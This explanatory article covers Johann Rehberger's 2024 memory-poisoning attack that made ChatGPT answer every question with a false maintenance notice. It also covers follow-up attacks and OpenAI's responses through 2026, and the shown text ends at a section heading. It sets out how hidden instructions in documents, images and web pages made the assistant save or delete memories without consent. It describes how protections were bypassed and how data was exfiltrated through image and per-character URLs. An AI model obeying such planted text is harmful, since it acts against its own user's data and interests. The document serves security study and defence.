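# Johann Rehberger's "Under Maintenance" Attack on ChatGPT's Memory

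## How ChatGPT's memory worked and how outside text could write to it

The "Under Maintenance" attack makes ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, useless to one user. A web page or document plants a false memory in the user's account, and ChatGPT then answers every question with a maintenance notice. The security researcher Johann Rehberger published the attack in July 2024 in Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*. It is an example of memory poisoning, which means causing an assistant to store a false or malicious memory that its user never asked for. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, now lists the technique under the title *Memory*.

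Rehberger is a red teamer, someone who attacks an organisation's systems on its behalf to find weak points. He has led red teams at Microsoft, Uber and the games company Electronic Arts, according to his *Speaker Profile* at the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Since 2018 he has published his findings on his blog, Embrace The Red, under the name wunderwuzzi.

The maintenance notice grew out of Rehberger's discovery, that May, that text from outside a conversation could write to ChatGPT's memory. The discovery involved an old weakness of language models and a new product feature.

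### Indirect prompt injection

A language model receives a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. In an application like ChatGPT, the developer supplies standing instructions at the top (the system prompt), the user types a question, and the application may add a web page or document written by a stranger. Only the developer and the user should be able to give the model instructions. But the application joins all of this text into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, and the same layers of the network process the whole sequence. As *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains, models lack a hard architectural boundary between instructions and data.

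In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in outside content, and the model obeys them as if its user had given them. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter has a model score job applications, and one candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without any access to the recruiter's system.

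Older systems also mixed data with commands. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), this ended in the 1980s, when a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent it by marking the input as data, which the database engine will then never execute. David C thinks the comparison with databases is dangerous because a language model only predicts the next token and has no mechanism to enforce such a mark. He argues that prompt injection may never go away in the way that SQL injection can. Rehberger had reached much the same view a year earlier in his paper *Trust No AI* (2024),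 where he wrote that no deterministic fix existed.

Developers label the parts of a prompt with tags that separate the user's words from other text, such as the contents of a web page, and they train models to respect the labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these labels as useful engineering but not a security boundary. One reason may be that models don't rely on the labels much. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activations, who the model takes to be the source of a passage. In one test conversation, the estimates depended on style and hardly changed with the tags. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% under tags that marked them as the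 user's. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. These models were newer than the one Rehberger attacked, so the result is consistent with what he saw but doesn't prove that the same thing happened inside ChatGPT in 2024.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced indirect prompt injection in February 2023, also showed that an injection could outlast the conversation it arrived in. In one demonstration, the researchers gave a mock chat application built on GPT-4 a simple store for notes. In the first session, an injection led the model to save part of the attack text as a note. The researchers then reset the model, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, when the attack took hold again.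 The payload (the attacker's text inside the outside content) was harmless and only made the model talk like a pirate. The researchers also warned that denial of service, an attack that makes a service unusable, could do more damage if combined with this kind of persistence.

In that mock-up the user still had to ask the model to look at its notes. ChatGPT's memory would remove the condition.

### The memory feature

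OpenAI announced its first test of memory, with a small portion of free and paying users, on 13 February 2024 in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). On 29 April, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), all subscribers to the paid Plus plan received it except those in Europe and Korea. By 5 September OpenAI had extended it to free accounts and to its Team and Enterprise plans. Learn Prompting's *Hacking ChatGPT's Memory System using Prompt Injection* dates Rehberger's experiments to May, in the first weeks after the Plus release.

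OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory by adding a tool, which is a function that the model can call by writing a message addressed to it. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", asked ChatGPT to print its system prompt and posted what he found on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) on 14 February. The tool was called "bio", and the system prompt described what happened to anything the model sent to it: "The information will appear in the model set context below in future conversations."

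Rehberger also extracted the system prompt, which ended with a "Model Set Context" section listing the stored memories. Each had a date other than the day it was saved, and he could not work out what the date meant. He described all this in *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* on Embrace The Red.

When a user asked ChatGPT to remember that they liked cookies, for example, the model wrote a sentence saying so and addressed it to the bio tool. The application saved the sentence and displayed "Memory updated" above the reply. When the user next opened a new chat, on any subject, the application pasted the sentence into the Model Set Context, and the model read it together with the first question. The model itself did not change, because the memory was a short list of notes that the application put back into the prompt every time.

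Several details of the design would matter to an attacker. The model decided when to save. A user did not have to name the tool, or even ask for anything, because OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be able to pick up details by itself as people talked. A save that nobody had requested was thus part of normal operation. Nor did the application ask before saving: as Rehberger later put it, OpenAI had decided against requiring a human in the loop. What the user got was the notice, after the fact, with a link to inspect the change. Even that was an improvement on the February test, if one goes by the statement that the technology site Thurrott quoted on the day of the April release, in which OpenAI presented the notice as a response to feedback. (OpenAI's own page carries the same wording under September.)

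The feature was also on by default. Deleting a conversation did not delete its memories, so a user who noticed something odd and deleted the chat would have removed the evidence, but the memories would still have affected later chats.

When the bio tool saved a sentence from a document as a memory, that sentence came back in the system prompt, next to OpenAI's own instructions. Developers intend the system prompt to outrank the user, and a retrieved document to inform the model without commanding it. It is hard to tell from outside whether being in the system prompt gave the sentence more influence over the model. Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, Rehberger's follow-up post, treats the question as nearly irrelevant because website text, user text, the system prompt and memories were all inside one trust boundary.

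### The experiments of May 2024

Rehberger wanted to know whether untrusted data could make ChatGPT call the bio tool. He tried three routine user actions that might bring a stranger's text into a chat.

Rehberger first got outside text to write to ChatGPT's memory by using an uploaded image. When a user asked ChatGPT to analyse a picture that contained instructions, the model followed them and saved a memory. He published a video of the whole sequence.

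The Google document relied on a newer feature, which OpenAI had begun offering to paying users on 16 May and which let them add files directly from Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive. Rehberger wrote up his result the day after he noticed the feature. His document held a short list of things to remember. Once a conversation referred to the document, ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory and drew on these memories in a new conversation. In a more elaborate version, he hid the instructions in a longer text, as a real attacker would, and planted more memories. The false facts in his demonstrations were deliberately silly. An Ars Technica article, partly preserved in Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity*, mentions a user who was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and insisted that the Earth was flat.

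Rehberger could create dozens of false memories at once, and a simple injection could also delete every memory the user already had. Neither operation required the user's consent. Deletion is in some ways worse, because the user can find a false memory in the settings and remove it, but cannot recover a deleted list of preferences built up over months.

Rehberger's attempt through browsing failed. He pointed ChatGPT at a page on his own server that held the kind of instructions he normally used, and ChatGPT fetched the page but refused to call the memory tool. This surprised him because the browsing tool had been an easy target a year earlier. Other researchers told him that their old demonstrations had also stopped working, and he inferred that OpenAI had quietly added protections. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes between the presence of an injection and its success. In this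 case, the hostile text reached the model but failed to control it.

Rehberger got past the resistance with two techniques. The first was to chain the saving of a memory to a more innocuous request, creating an image, which ChatGPT would often do when a web page instructed it to. This worked "at least 2-3 times". The second, which he had used earlier against Google's Gemini, was to delay the action: the injected text sets it up, and the model carries it out only at a later turn of the conversation. He got this to work a few times and called it "flaky".

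By the time of the follow-up post, Rehberger had made small wording changes to his test pages for adding and deleting memories, and they now worked "close to 100%" of the time. A third page made ChatGPT draw a picture based on what it had stored about the user, so outside text could use the memory's contents as well as change them. The pages were simple, and Rehberger used no automated search to find effective phrasings. He put them online so that readers with access to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, could try them.

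These figures are a practitioner's impressions, with no number of trials given for either "2-3 times" or "close to 100%." Rehberger noted that the page for adding memories might fail if the account already held some, and he supplied another that worked better in that case. He also warned that ChatGPT sometimes called tools at random, but a random call is unlikely to have copied a stranger's document into memory bullet by bullet. The demonstrations show that the attack was possible by all three routes, but not how often it would have worked on ordinary users, with ordinary documents and accounts full of old memories.

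### Why the browsing protection was not an enforced control

When his first attempts to write to memory through browsing failed, Rehberger assumed that OpenAI had built a real security control. He thought the application tracked whether outside content had entered a conversation and, if it had, refused to run any tools from then on. Ordinary program code enforces such a rule, so however an attacker words a web page, and even if the page completely fools the model, the application rejects the model's request to save a memory.

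In Rehberger's tests, a web page's wording determined whether it triggered ChatGPT's memory tool, even when the browsing tool, server and kind of chat were the same. Before he tried the memory tool, he had found that web pages could quite often trigger image creation, a strong hint that there was no general block on pages triggering tools. He concluded that the protection existed only "at the LLM layer", meaning that it depended on a model's judgement of the text, which better text could change.

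A single successful save is enough to rule out a blanket block on tool calls after browsing, but it doesn't show what OpenAI had done. Rehberger, who couldn't see inside the system, guessed that a second language model was checking queries or responses for instructions. Additional training of the main model could have produced similar behaviour. The uncertainty matters little to users, because either measure makes an attack less likely without ruling it out. David C similarly points out that filters looking for known attack phrases can miss an attack because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase it.

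Rehberger also found that the protection did not apply to images or to documents from connected apps, though a stranger can create those as easily as a web page. In the follow-up post, he wrote that exploitation had become slightly harder but that "an actual security control" against uncontrolled tool use was still missing. By then, OpenAI had closed his report on the memory tool without accepting it as a security vulnerability.

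## The "under maintenance" attack, step by step

Most of the memories that Rehberger planted in May 2024 were silly facts. A false memory that a user is 102 years old leads to some odd answers, but the user can carry on working. In July he planted a one-sentence memory about how ChatGPT should reply, and it spoiled every later conversation. OpenAI had classed memory injection as a model safety issue, but on his blog, Embrace The Red, Rehberger presented the new attack as evidence that memory injection was a security problem.

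### What the victim sees

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to summarise a document from a stranger. The document contains a passage instructing the model to save a particular sentence with the memory tool, and the model saves it. A web page can contain the same passage.

"Memory updated" now appears above the reply, a warning sign that is easy to overlook because ChatGPT often saves details unprompted. In both sample texts Rehberger published, he also tells the model to print the maintenance notice as soon as it has saved the memory, so that he could quickly see that the save had worked. A victim would probably see "Sorry. ChatGPT is currently under maintenance." instead of the summary.

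The natural reaction is to start a new chat. But the new prompt also contains the stored sentence, so the same notice comes back whatever the user asks. The hostile document is no longer part of the conversation, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything more.

ChatGPT is still working normally, in that the model receives each question and composes a reply, and other users notice nothing.

### A preference and an order

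The text an attacker puts in a document, called the payload, is distinct from the memory it leaves behind. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes the payload as an instruction pattern that gets the system to store the target memory as if it were legitimate. Rehberger's two samples have different payloads and leave differently worded memories.

One sample leaves a first-person statement in ChatGPT's memory that the user really likes it when ChatGPT answers every question with the maintenance notice. Its payload spells the sentence out vertically, so the model has to reassemble it. The other sample leaves a direct order to stop answering questions and always give the notice. Its payload is laid out like a project plan, with an objective and a required form of response.

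The order looks more like an attack, but a filter could not reject every memory worded as an order, because people have good reasons to save standing instructions, such as always replying in French. The preference is even harder to detect from its wording. OpenAI built the memory feature to store what users like, and "I like cookies" has much the same grammar as the planted sentence. The planted sentence is suspicious because of its content, since hardly anyone wants a chatbot that never answers. A filter that checked whether a user could plausibly want this would have a fair chance of catching both samples, but it would be much less likely to catch a planted liking for one brand of drink.

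*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes the same problem in AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. In one example, a sentence on a web page leads an agent to store a preference for skipping two-factor verification, and the agent skips that step in all later sessions. The sentence resembles something a user might say.

Saving the sentence also changes whose preference it describes, because "I" ordinarily means the person who wrote the document, but in ChatGPT's memory it means the account holder. *Is it my preference?* (2026) examines a version of this mistake that requires no lie, in which an agent reads a truthful post about what another agent's user prefers and stores the preference as its own user's. Because the post is true and correctly identifies its publisher, it gets past a model that reviews content for attacks, and existing defences that track where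 information came from don't cover the error either.

Rehberger did not compare his two wordings, but some later evidence favours the first person. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) varied the style and position of injected text in tests on two agents, and first-person wording at the top of the outside content planted memories most often. Position mattered more than style, with a success rate of 73.3% at the top and 59.6% at the bottom. Those agents work differently from the ChatGPT of 2024, so this only hints at why Rehberger made the preference the centre of his demonstration.

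### One write, many answers

Pulipaka and colleagues give a compact notation for assistants with memory, and it fits this case well. Let M be the memory bank, the set of everything that the assistant has stored about a user. In each session the user submits an input U = (q, d), where q is the user's own question and d is any document or page that comes with it. W is the mechanism that writes memories. It takes the input and the existing memories, and produces whatever is to be added. After the session, the memory bank is

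M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

The symbol ∪ means that the new memories join the old ones. Later the user opens another chat and submits a new input, U′. R is the retrieval mechanism, which chooses memories from M′ to put in front of the model. G is the generation of a response by the model, and y is the answer:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

Suppose a user has one stored memory, that they like cookies. They ask for a summary (q) of a document that contains the payload (d). If the attack works, W(U, M) = {a}, where a is the planted preference for maintenance notices, and M′ contains both the cookie memory and a. The next day the user asks about train times and attaches nothing. The attacker controlled only d, which does not appear in the second equation, but a still does because it is part of M′.

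The planted sentence a reaches the model only if R selects it. The ChatGPT that Rehberger attacked did not select memories by topic, so R(U′, M′) was M′, and the answer was G(U′, M′) whatever the user asked about. After a single write, the model would read the planted sentence with every later question.

The attack suited ChatGPT's simple design, but many other memory systems retrieve only the memories whose meaning is close to the question. In those systems, a planted preference for a brand of drink would come up when the user went shopping, which is when the attacker wants it. The maintenance memory applies to all questions but doesn't closely resemble any particular one, so a selective system might often leave it out. An attacker would have to reword it to resemble the questions the victim was likely to ask.

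For the attack to succeed, the assistant has to save the memory, retrieve it later, and then act on it. Retrieval is certain when R returns everything. Saving the memory and acting on it depend on how a model responds to text, and it may not respond the same way every time.

### How the user recovers

Deleting the conversation where the attack happened does not change M′. Arguing with ChatGPT in a new chat changes only U′. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) tested this kind of correction on agents with a malicious memory, and the unwanted behaviour returned when a later task made the agent retrieve the memory. Asking ChatGPT to forget the sentence might work, but the request would go to the same model that is answering every message with the notice.

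The remedy in Rehberger's post bypasses the model. The user opens the list of memories in ChatGPT's settings and deletes the suspicious one, which removes a from M′. The user can also turn off the memory feature, so that R returns nothing, but then loses the useful memories too.

Embrace The Red's later post on stealing data through memory, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, mentions temporary chats, which do not use memory. If ChatGPT answers normally in a temporary chat but claims to be under maintenance everywhere else, the fault is very likely in the account's memory.

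### Other ways to deny service

Information security traditionally protects confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (freedom from improper change) and availability (readiness for use). In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger listed the maintenance attack under loss of availability, which he thought people discussed less often than the other two when talking about prompt injection. But the attack starts as a loss of integrity, because someone other than the user changes the stored memories.

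The same paper describes an email with instructions that make Microsoft's Copilot refuse to summarise it. The user loses one summary but can still read the email. Another idea was to trap ChatGPT in a loop with a tool whose output included an instruction to call it again. OpenAI had thought of this, and ChatGPT stopped after 10 calls. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) describes a newer, related attack that makes a reasoning model think at extreme length.

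Limits on running time, output length and the number of requests help protect against attacks that consume computing power, but they would not stop a false maintenance notice, which is a short reply to an ordinary question and takes little computing power. Of the measures Rehberger recommended for protecting availability, only having a person approve tool calls directly addresses the planted memory.

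Attackers can also make a safety filter block its users' harmless requests. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) searched for short strings that would make a filter mistake such requests for dangerous ones. With full access to the parameters of Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, they found strings of about 30 characters that made it block over 97% of requests. The filter dates from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

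This attack can also last, because the string stays in a prompt template (text that the user's software adds to every request) until someone removes it. But the attacker first has to alter a file on the victim's computer or persuade the victim to adopt a doctored template. Zhang and colleagues also made ChatGPT refuse 78% of requests by fine-tuning it (training it further) on 20 poisoned examples, which requires access to the training process.

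A "jamming" attack puts hostile text in a collection of documents that a system searches before it answers. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) covers one variety in which the planted document instructs the model to refuse. The document can keep causing refusals as long as it stays in the collection, but only for questions that lead the system to retrieve it.

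The maintenance attack is set apart by both its persistence and how little access it required. The victim only had to let ChatGPT read something, and the application then stored the hostile sentence and brought it back in every new chat. The email and tool-loop attacks need no more access than that, but their effects end with the task or the conversation.

### The evidence and the harm

Rehberger provided screenshots, a video of the whole sequence, and the two sample texts, which he said had worked recently. This is good evidence that the attack was possible, and readers could test his claim by trying the texts on their own accounts.

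It is poor evidence of how often the attack would succeed. Embrace The Red gives no success rate or number of trials and reports no victims. The "close to 100%" in its earlier post referred to pages that added or deleted memories, and Rehberger did not test the maintenance notice for that figure. Even if the same rate applied to the notice, it would only measure how often ChatGPT saved the memory. Rehberger wrote that ChatGPT would refuse every future response, but he did not measure how reliably it followed the stored sentence, for instance in a long conversation or in an account with a hundred other memories.

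Attack texts like these also stop working over time. The payload for Rehberger's data-stealing attack stopped working at some point that July, and he had to find another. If the maintenance samples failed for a reader a month later, that would not show that the original demonstration was wrong.

The attack did little direct harm. It affected one account at a time and destroyed nothing, and anyone who knew where to look could undo it in a minute. It was also easy to notice, so it was a poor choice for an attacker who wants to keep getting something from the victim over a long period.

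The maintenance notice is worse than a plain refusal. If a chatbot suddenly declined to answer anything, some people would look for the cause. A maintenance notice gives them one, and the sensible response is to wait. The notice was also believable that summer. According to OpenAI (2024), ChatGPT had higher error rates than usual for more than two hours on 17 June, and at one point most requests failed. OpenAI's *Outage on ChatGPT and API Platform* (2024) records a full outage of 23 minutes on 5 July. Anyone who waited on those days got the service back. Real maintenance can also disrupt the service. OpenAI (2026) traced a disruption of about an hour on 19 July 2026 to maintenance of its cloud infrastructure.

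A suspicious user could check OpenAI's public status page, but it reports availability in aggregate and can miss a problem that affects only some accounts. The false notice also arrives as a normal chat message, which shows that the model is running. In the real incidents, requests failed, conversations did not load, or users received empty replies. People who know how ChatGPT works might spot the difference. Rehberger expected others to need help, and told his readers to be prepared to clean up their parents' ChatGPT memories over the holidays.

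## How OpenAI responded, from 2024 to 2026

When Rehberger reported in May 2024 that outside text could write to ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue". It did not publish its reasons, which Rehberger said he would have liked to understand. It also appears never to have replied publicly to the maintenance post that followed in July. The best guide to its thinking is its rules for such reports at the time and what it later chose to fix.

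### The 2023 bounty rules

In 2023 OpenAI started a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, on Bugcrowd's platform. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* reports rewards of $200 to $6,500 per flaw. The program covered ChatGPT but excluded problems with the content of its prompts and responses unless they had "an additional directly verifiable security impact". OpenAI said it excluded them because model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to report those issues through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

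This makes sense for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. If a prompt gets ChatGPT to write malware, there is no faulty line of code to correct, and training the model against that wording leaves many others. The label also had some basis for memory injection, which exploits much the same weakness.

But the rules had an exception for verifiable security impact, and Rehberger had a good case that his attack qualified. On Embrace The Red, he objected that it "clearly impacts integrity of the memories stored in the user's profile" and had nothing to do with model safety. Anyone could verify the impact by comparing the list of memories before and after the attack. It let an attacker add to or wipe the stored data without ever logging in to the account. The maintenance attack later also showed a loss of availability.

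The point about discrete bugs is also weaker for memory than for jailbreaks. OpenAI may have been unable to stop the model from following malicious instructions, but every save passed through ordinary application code, where the company could have asked for the user's approval.

Rehberger has the stronger argument that this was a security flaw. OpenAI could still have answered that ChatGPT was meant to save things without being asked, that the user had chosen to show it the document, and that the resulting memory was visible and easy to delete. That defence is fair when the memory is one silly fact, but it does not cover a web page that erases every memory in the account, which users did not want and which was not needed for any feature to work. The flaw's severity is a separate question, and OpenAI could have accepted the report and given it a low rating.

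### SpAIware

In June 2024, a month before the maintenance post, Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration that was much harder to class as a safety issue. He planted the same kind of memory, but this one acted as spyware, making the ChatGPT app for macOS send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to an attacker's server in every later chat. He called the attack SpAIware and published it in September.

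The attack used an old method of exfiltration, which means sending a user's data to an attacker without the user's consent. ChatGPT could display images from the web. The attacker injected an instruction to display an image from the attacker's server, with the user's words in the image's address. When the app requested the image, it sent those words to the server. The image could be invisible.

Rehberger had reported this channel in April 2023. That December OpenAI added a check, url_safe, to determine whether an address was safe to display. But the check ran in the user's copy of the application, and at first only the web version had it. The iPhone app stayed vulnerable, and the macOS and Android apps came out in 2024 with the same vulnerability, according to Embrace The Red. Memory made the vulnerability worse because the leak no longer ended with the conversation. Rehberger thought it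 was technically possible for an attacker to also use the connection to send new instructions to an account.

OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in the macOS app in September 2024, with version 1.2024.247, and Rehberger presented the attack at a security conference on 20 September. The fix stopped the app from sending messages to an attacker's server through images. Rehberger stated explicitly that a website or document could still plant any memory, so the update did not protect against the maintenance attack, which doesn't send data anywhere.

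OpenAI's two decisions fit its 2023 rules. Leaking private chats has an obvious security impact, and a missing check in one app is a discrete bug. But the planted memory made the leak persist, and an attacker who lost one exfiltration channel could look for another.

### Later attacks on the write path

OpenAI tried to keep web pages away from memory. By the time the security company Tenable studied the system, ChatGPT no longer read the pages it opened but passed them to a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. This is safer than training one model to resist hostile pages, because a page can't make SearchGPT reveal or change memories it can't access.

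The weak point was SearchGPT's answer, which went back into the conversation with ChatGPT. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes a hostile page that makes SearchGPT include further instructions in its answer. ChatGPT then reads them and saves a memory. An attacker doesn't need a website, because a comment on someone else's blog post is enough.

Tenable sent OpenAI the full report on 30 December 2024, after a week of being referred to a Bugcrowd page that it said it could not use. It then asked for a status update six times. The advisory's timeline ends with the last request, on 16 March 2025, and lists no fix. In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* reported that the company had worked with OpenAI to fix some of a larger group of flaws, and that several of its demonstrations still worked with GPT-5. It is unclear whether memory injection was one of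 these, because Tenable's published memory demonstration used the older GPT-4o.

By September 2025, OpenAI had also put two restrictions on memory, according to *ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat once that chat had used a connector, which links ChatGPT to a service such as Gmail or Google Drive. ChatGPT also would not open a web address that an attacker had put into memory. The connector restriction resembles the control that Rehberger looked for but did not find in May 2024, when a Google document could cause ChatGPT to save memories without restriction.

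Radware's researcher, Zvika Babo, got around both restrictions. The connector restriction worked in only one direction, so a chat could still read memory first and use a connector afterwards. A file that the user shared with ChatGPT could also still cause it to save memories. Babo's file added a memory instructing ChatGPT to open a particular email from the attacker whenever the user wrote something, and to follow the instructions in that email. The memory contained nothing for ChatGPT to refuse to open, because the web addresses were in the email.

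By then, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to an address, so Babo supplied many fixed addresses, each standing for one character, and had ChatGPT spell out the stolen text by opening them in order. He also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. That attack is more like the maintenance notice, because all the damage happens inside the account and blocking exfiltration doesn't prevent it.

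Babo reported his findings on 26 September 2025, and Radware dates OpenAI's fix to 16 December without describing it. OpenAI may have stopped shared files from writing memories, or it may only have closed the leak. Only the first change would prevent a shared file from delivering the maintenance attack. Rehberger's payload needs no connector or web address, so neither of the earlier restrictions would have blocked a file containing it.

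### The Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a second bounty program, for abuse and safety risks that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. Its safety and security teams both sort the reports and can move them between the two programs. A researcher in Rehberger's position could therefore still receive a reward even if OpenAI called the finding a safety issue.

The new program covers prompt injection by third parties. OpenAI (2026) requires that the attacker's text reliably hijack a victim's agent into doing something harmful or leaking sensitive information, and that the behaviour be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

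A maintenance memory might qualify. The text comes from a third party, and an attack that works at all could probably reach the 50% threshold, though someone would have to measure its success rate, which Rehberger never did for the notice. It is less clear whether an ordinary chat counts as an agent. OpenAI's examples are its browser and ChatGPT Agent, while SecurityWeek's longer list includes connectors and "other ChatGPT tools".

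The main obstacle is showing enough harm. For harmful actions outside its listed categories, OpenAI wants evidence of "plausible and material harm". The attack sends no data out of the account, and the only action ChatGPT takes is to save a sentence. The chatbot is then useless until the user finds the right settings page, which is weak evidence of material harm unless the user needed ChatGPT urgently.

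A discretionary clause also lets OpenAI reward a flaw that offers a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". (OpenAI was already asking for something discrete in 2023.) Asking the user before saving a memory would be such a step. So the maintenance attack would probably fail under the main category but have an arguable case under the discretionary clause. Babo's falsified medical history would have a much better chance of a reward.

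### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's strictest defence against prompt injection is an optional setting called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced it in February 2026 for organisations such as businesses and schools, and personal accounts began to get it in June. OpenAI calls the setting deterministic. It switches capabilities off, so a cleverly worded web page can't make the model use them.

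In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only cached copies of web pages, may not show images in ordinary replies, and cannot download files. Agent mode and deep research, a feature for long investigations on the web, are turned off. These restrictions are meant to block the last step of a data theft, when the data leaves.

Lockdown Mode does not restrict memory writes. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* states that the setting leaves memory and file uploads unchanged, and warns that instructions hidden in an uploaded file or a cached page can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour. Someone who turned it on and then uploaded a hostile document would be as exposed to a maintenance memory as anyone else. This is hardly a defect in a tool built to prevent exfiltration, but users could easily assume from the name that it protects them from more.

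Willison (2026) also concluded from the existence of Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. He quoted OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, who described the mode as a tool for people at elevated risk and "not meant for everyone".

For a time, Lockdown Mode failed to provide even this narrower protection. ChatGPT can preview a web page inside a chat, in a sandbox that keeps the page's code away from the user's data and from outside servers. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that code in a preview could use a frame nested inside the preview's own to open a pop-up window without the sandbox's restrictions. An attacker could use the pop-up to send out chat data despite Lockdown Mode, and in the desktop app the victim didn't have to click anything. The flaw was in how conventional software handled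 windows, so OpenAI could fix it like an ordinary software bug. It did so on 18 September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

### ChatGPT's memory controls in late 2026

The memory that Rehberger attacked was a list of notes that ChatGPT wrote during conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that also drew on past chats, and in June 2026 it began making a much-improved version of that process the basis of the whole feature. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the process, also called dreaming, combines information from many conversations and updates it over time. For example, in August, a plan to visit Singapore in July becomes a record of having been there. Some users can still switch back to the old list.

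People on the new system can see and correct a deliberately incomplete summary of what ChatGPT remembers. Below a reply, ChatGPT may also show "Sources" that helped to personalise it, such as a saved memory, old chat, file or email, but this list may be incomplete too. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, mentions neither a "Memory updated" notice nor any approval before ChatGPT saves something, though Tenable still saw the notice in its 2025 tests. A background process has no obvious moment to show such a notice.

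A maintenance memory might be less effective under this system, because ChatGPT now looks for context relevant to the question instead of reading out a full list. But instructions about how to respond are among the things OpenAI most wants memory to keep, and the planted sentence is written as one. It is not known whether the background process would keep, drop or soften it.

Recovery has become more complicated since 2024, when the victim only had to delete one entry. OpenAI now tells users to delete unwanted information everywhere it appears, which can mean the summary, the saved memories, the original chat, stored files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place. If a user turns memory off and later on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from the chats that remain. A victim who removed the planted sentence but kept the chat with the hostile document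 might therefore see it come back, depending on whether ChatGPT treats the document's text as a fact about the user. OpenAI does not explain how ChatGPT distinguishes the two.

The older kind of saved memory stays until the user deletes it, even if they turn off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to it. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes these memories as details that the user has "explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", which does not fit memories planted by an attacker.

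Temporary chats can now draw on existing memories, so a user checking whether memory is causing a fault has to select "Unpersonalized" before the chat begins. But a temporary chat never creates or updates memories. Opening a stranger's document in one is therefore the simplest protection OpenAI offers against the maintenance attack, as long as the user doesn't save the chat afterwards, because saving turns it into a regular chat.

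### Rehberger's recommendations and what OpenAI adopted

At the end of his 2024 posts, Rehberger advised developers to make the application ask the user before running a tool in risky conditions, and always before deleting all memories. OpenAI had already added a similar check to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build for a particular purpose. Their creators can set a flag that makes ChatGPT ask for approval before it acts on an outside service. Rehberger welcomed this on his blog, Embrace The Red, despite the clumsy display. OpenAI documents no equivalent for memory.

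He also wanted ChatGPT to stop calling sensitive tools automatically once untrusted text had entered a chat. OpenAI has partly done this through the separate browsing model and the restriction on using memory after a connector, but as of September 2025 it had not added a similar protection for files that users share. OpenAI's help pages don't mention the limit he proposed on how many memories one request can add. Such a limit would have prevented him from planting dozens of false facts at once, but it would not have blocked the maintenance notice, which takes only one sentence.

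Rehberger's most ambitious suggestion was to track where text comes from. The application would tag anything from a web page or file as untrusted and keep the tag on whatever the model derived from it, so that a rule could block the result from being stored. The "Sources" display gives users some of this information, but only after a memory has affected a reply. OpenAI may also track origins internally without having said so.

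Rehberger also asked vendors to document which risks they accept, so that users know what those risks are. OpenAI has made more progress on this request than on his others. On its Lockdown Mode page, it openly describes what a hidden instruction can still do.

The redesign of memory has changed how useful these proposals are. Approval and bulk limits both depend on ChatGPT saving something at a distinct moment. If a background process rewrites a summary of months of conversation, there may be no such moment, and a user asked to approve the whole summary could easily miss one bad line. Tracking would matter more, since the process would need to distinguish what the user typed in an old chat from what came from somebody else's document. Rehberger did not think even tracking would give complete protection, because the model occasionally makes random tool calls.

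## What later attacks and tests show about persistent memory

Rehberger reported no victims of the maintenance attack, and an attacker has no obvious way to make money from a chatbot that refuses to answer. By early 2026, ordinary businesses were trying to plant memories with a clearer commercial use, which would make chatbots recommend their products.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

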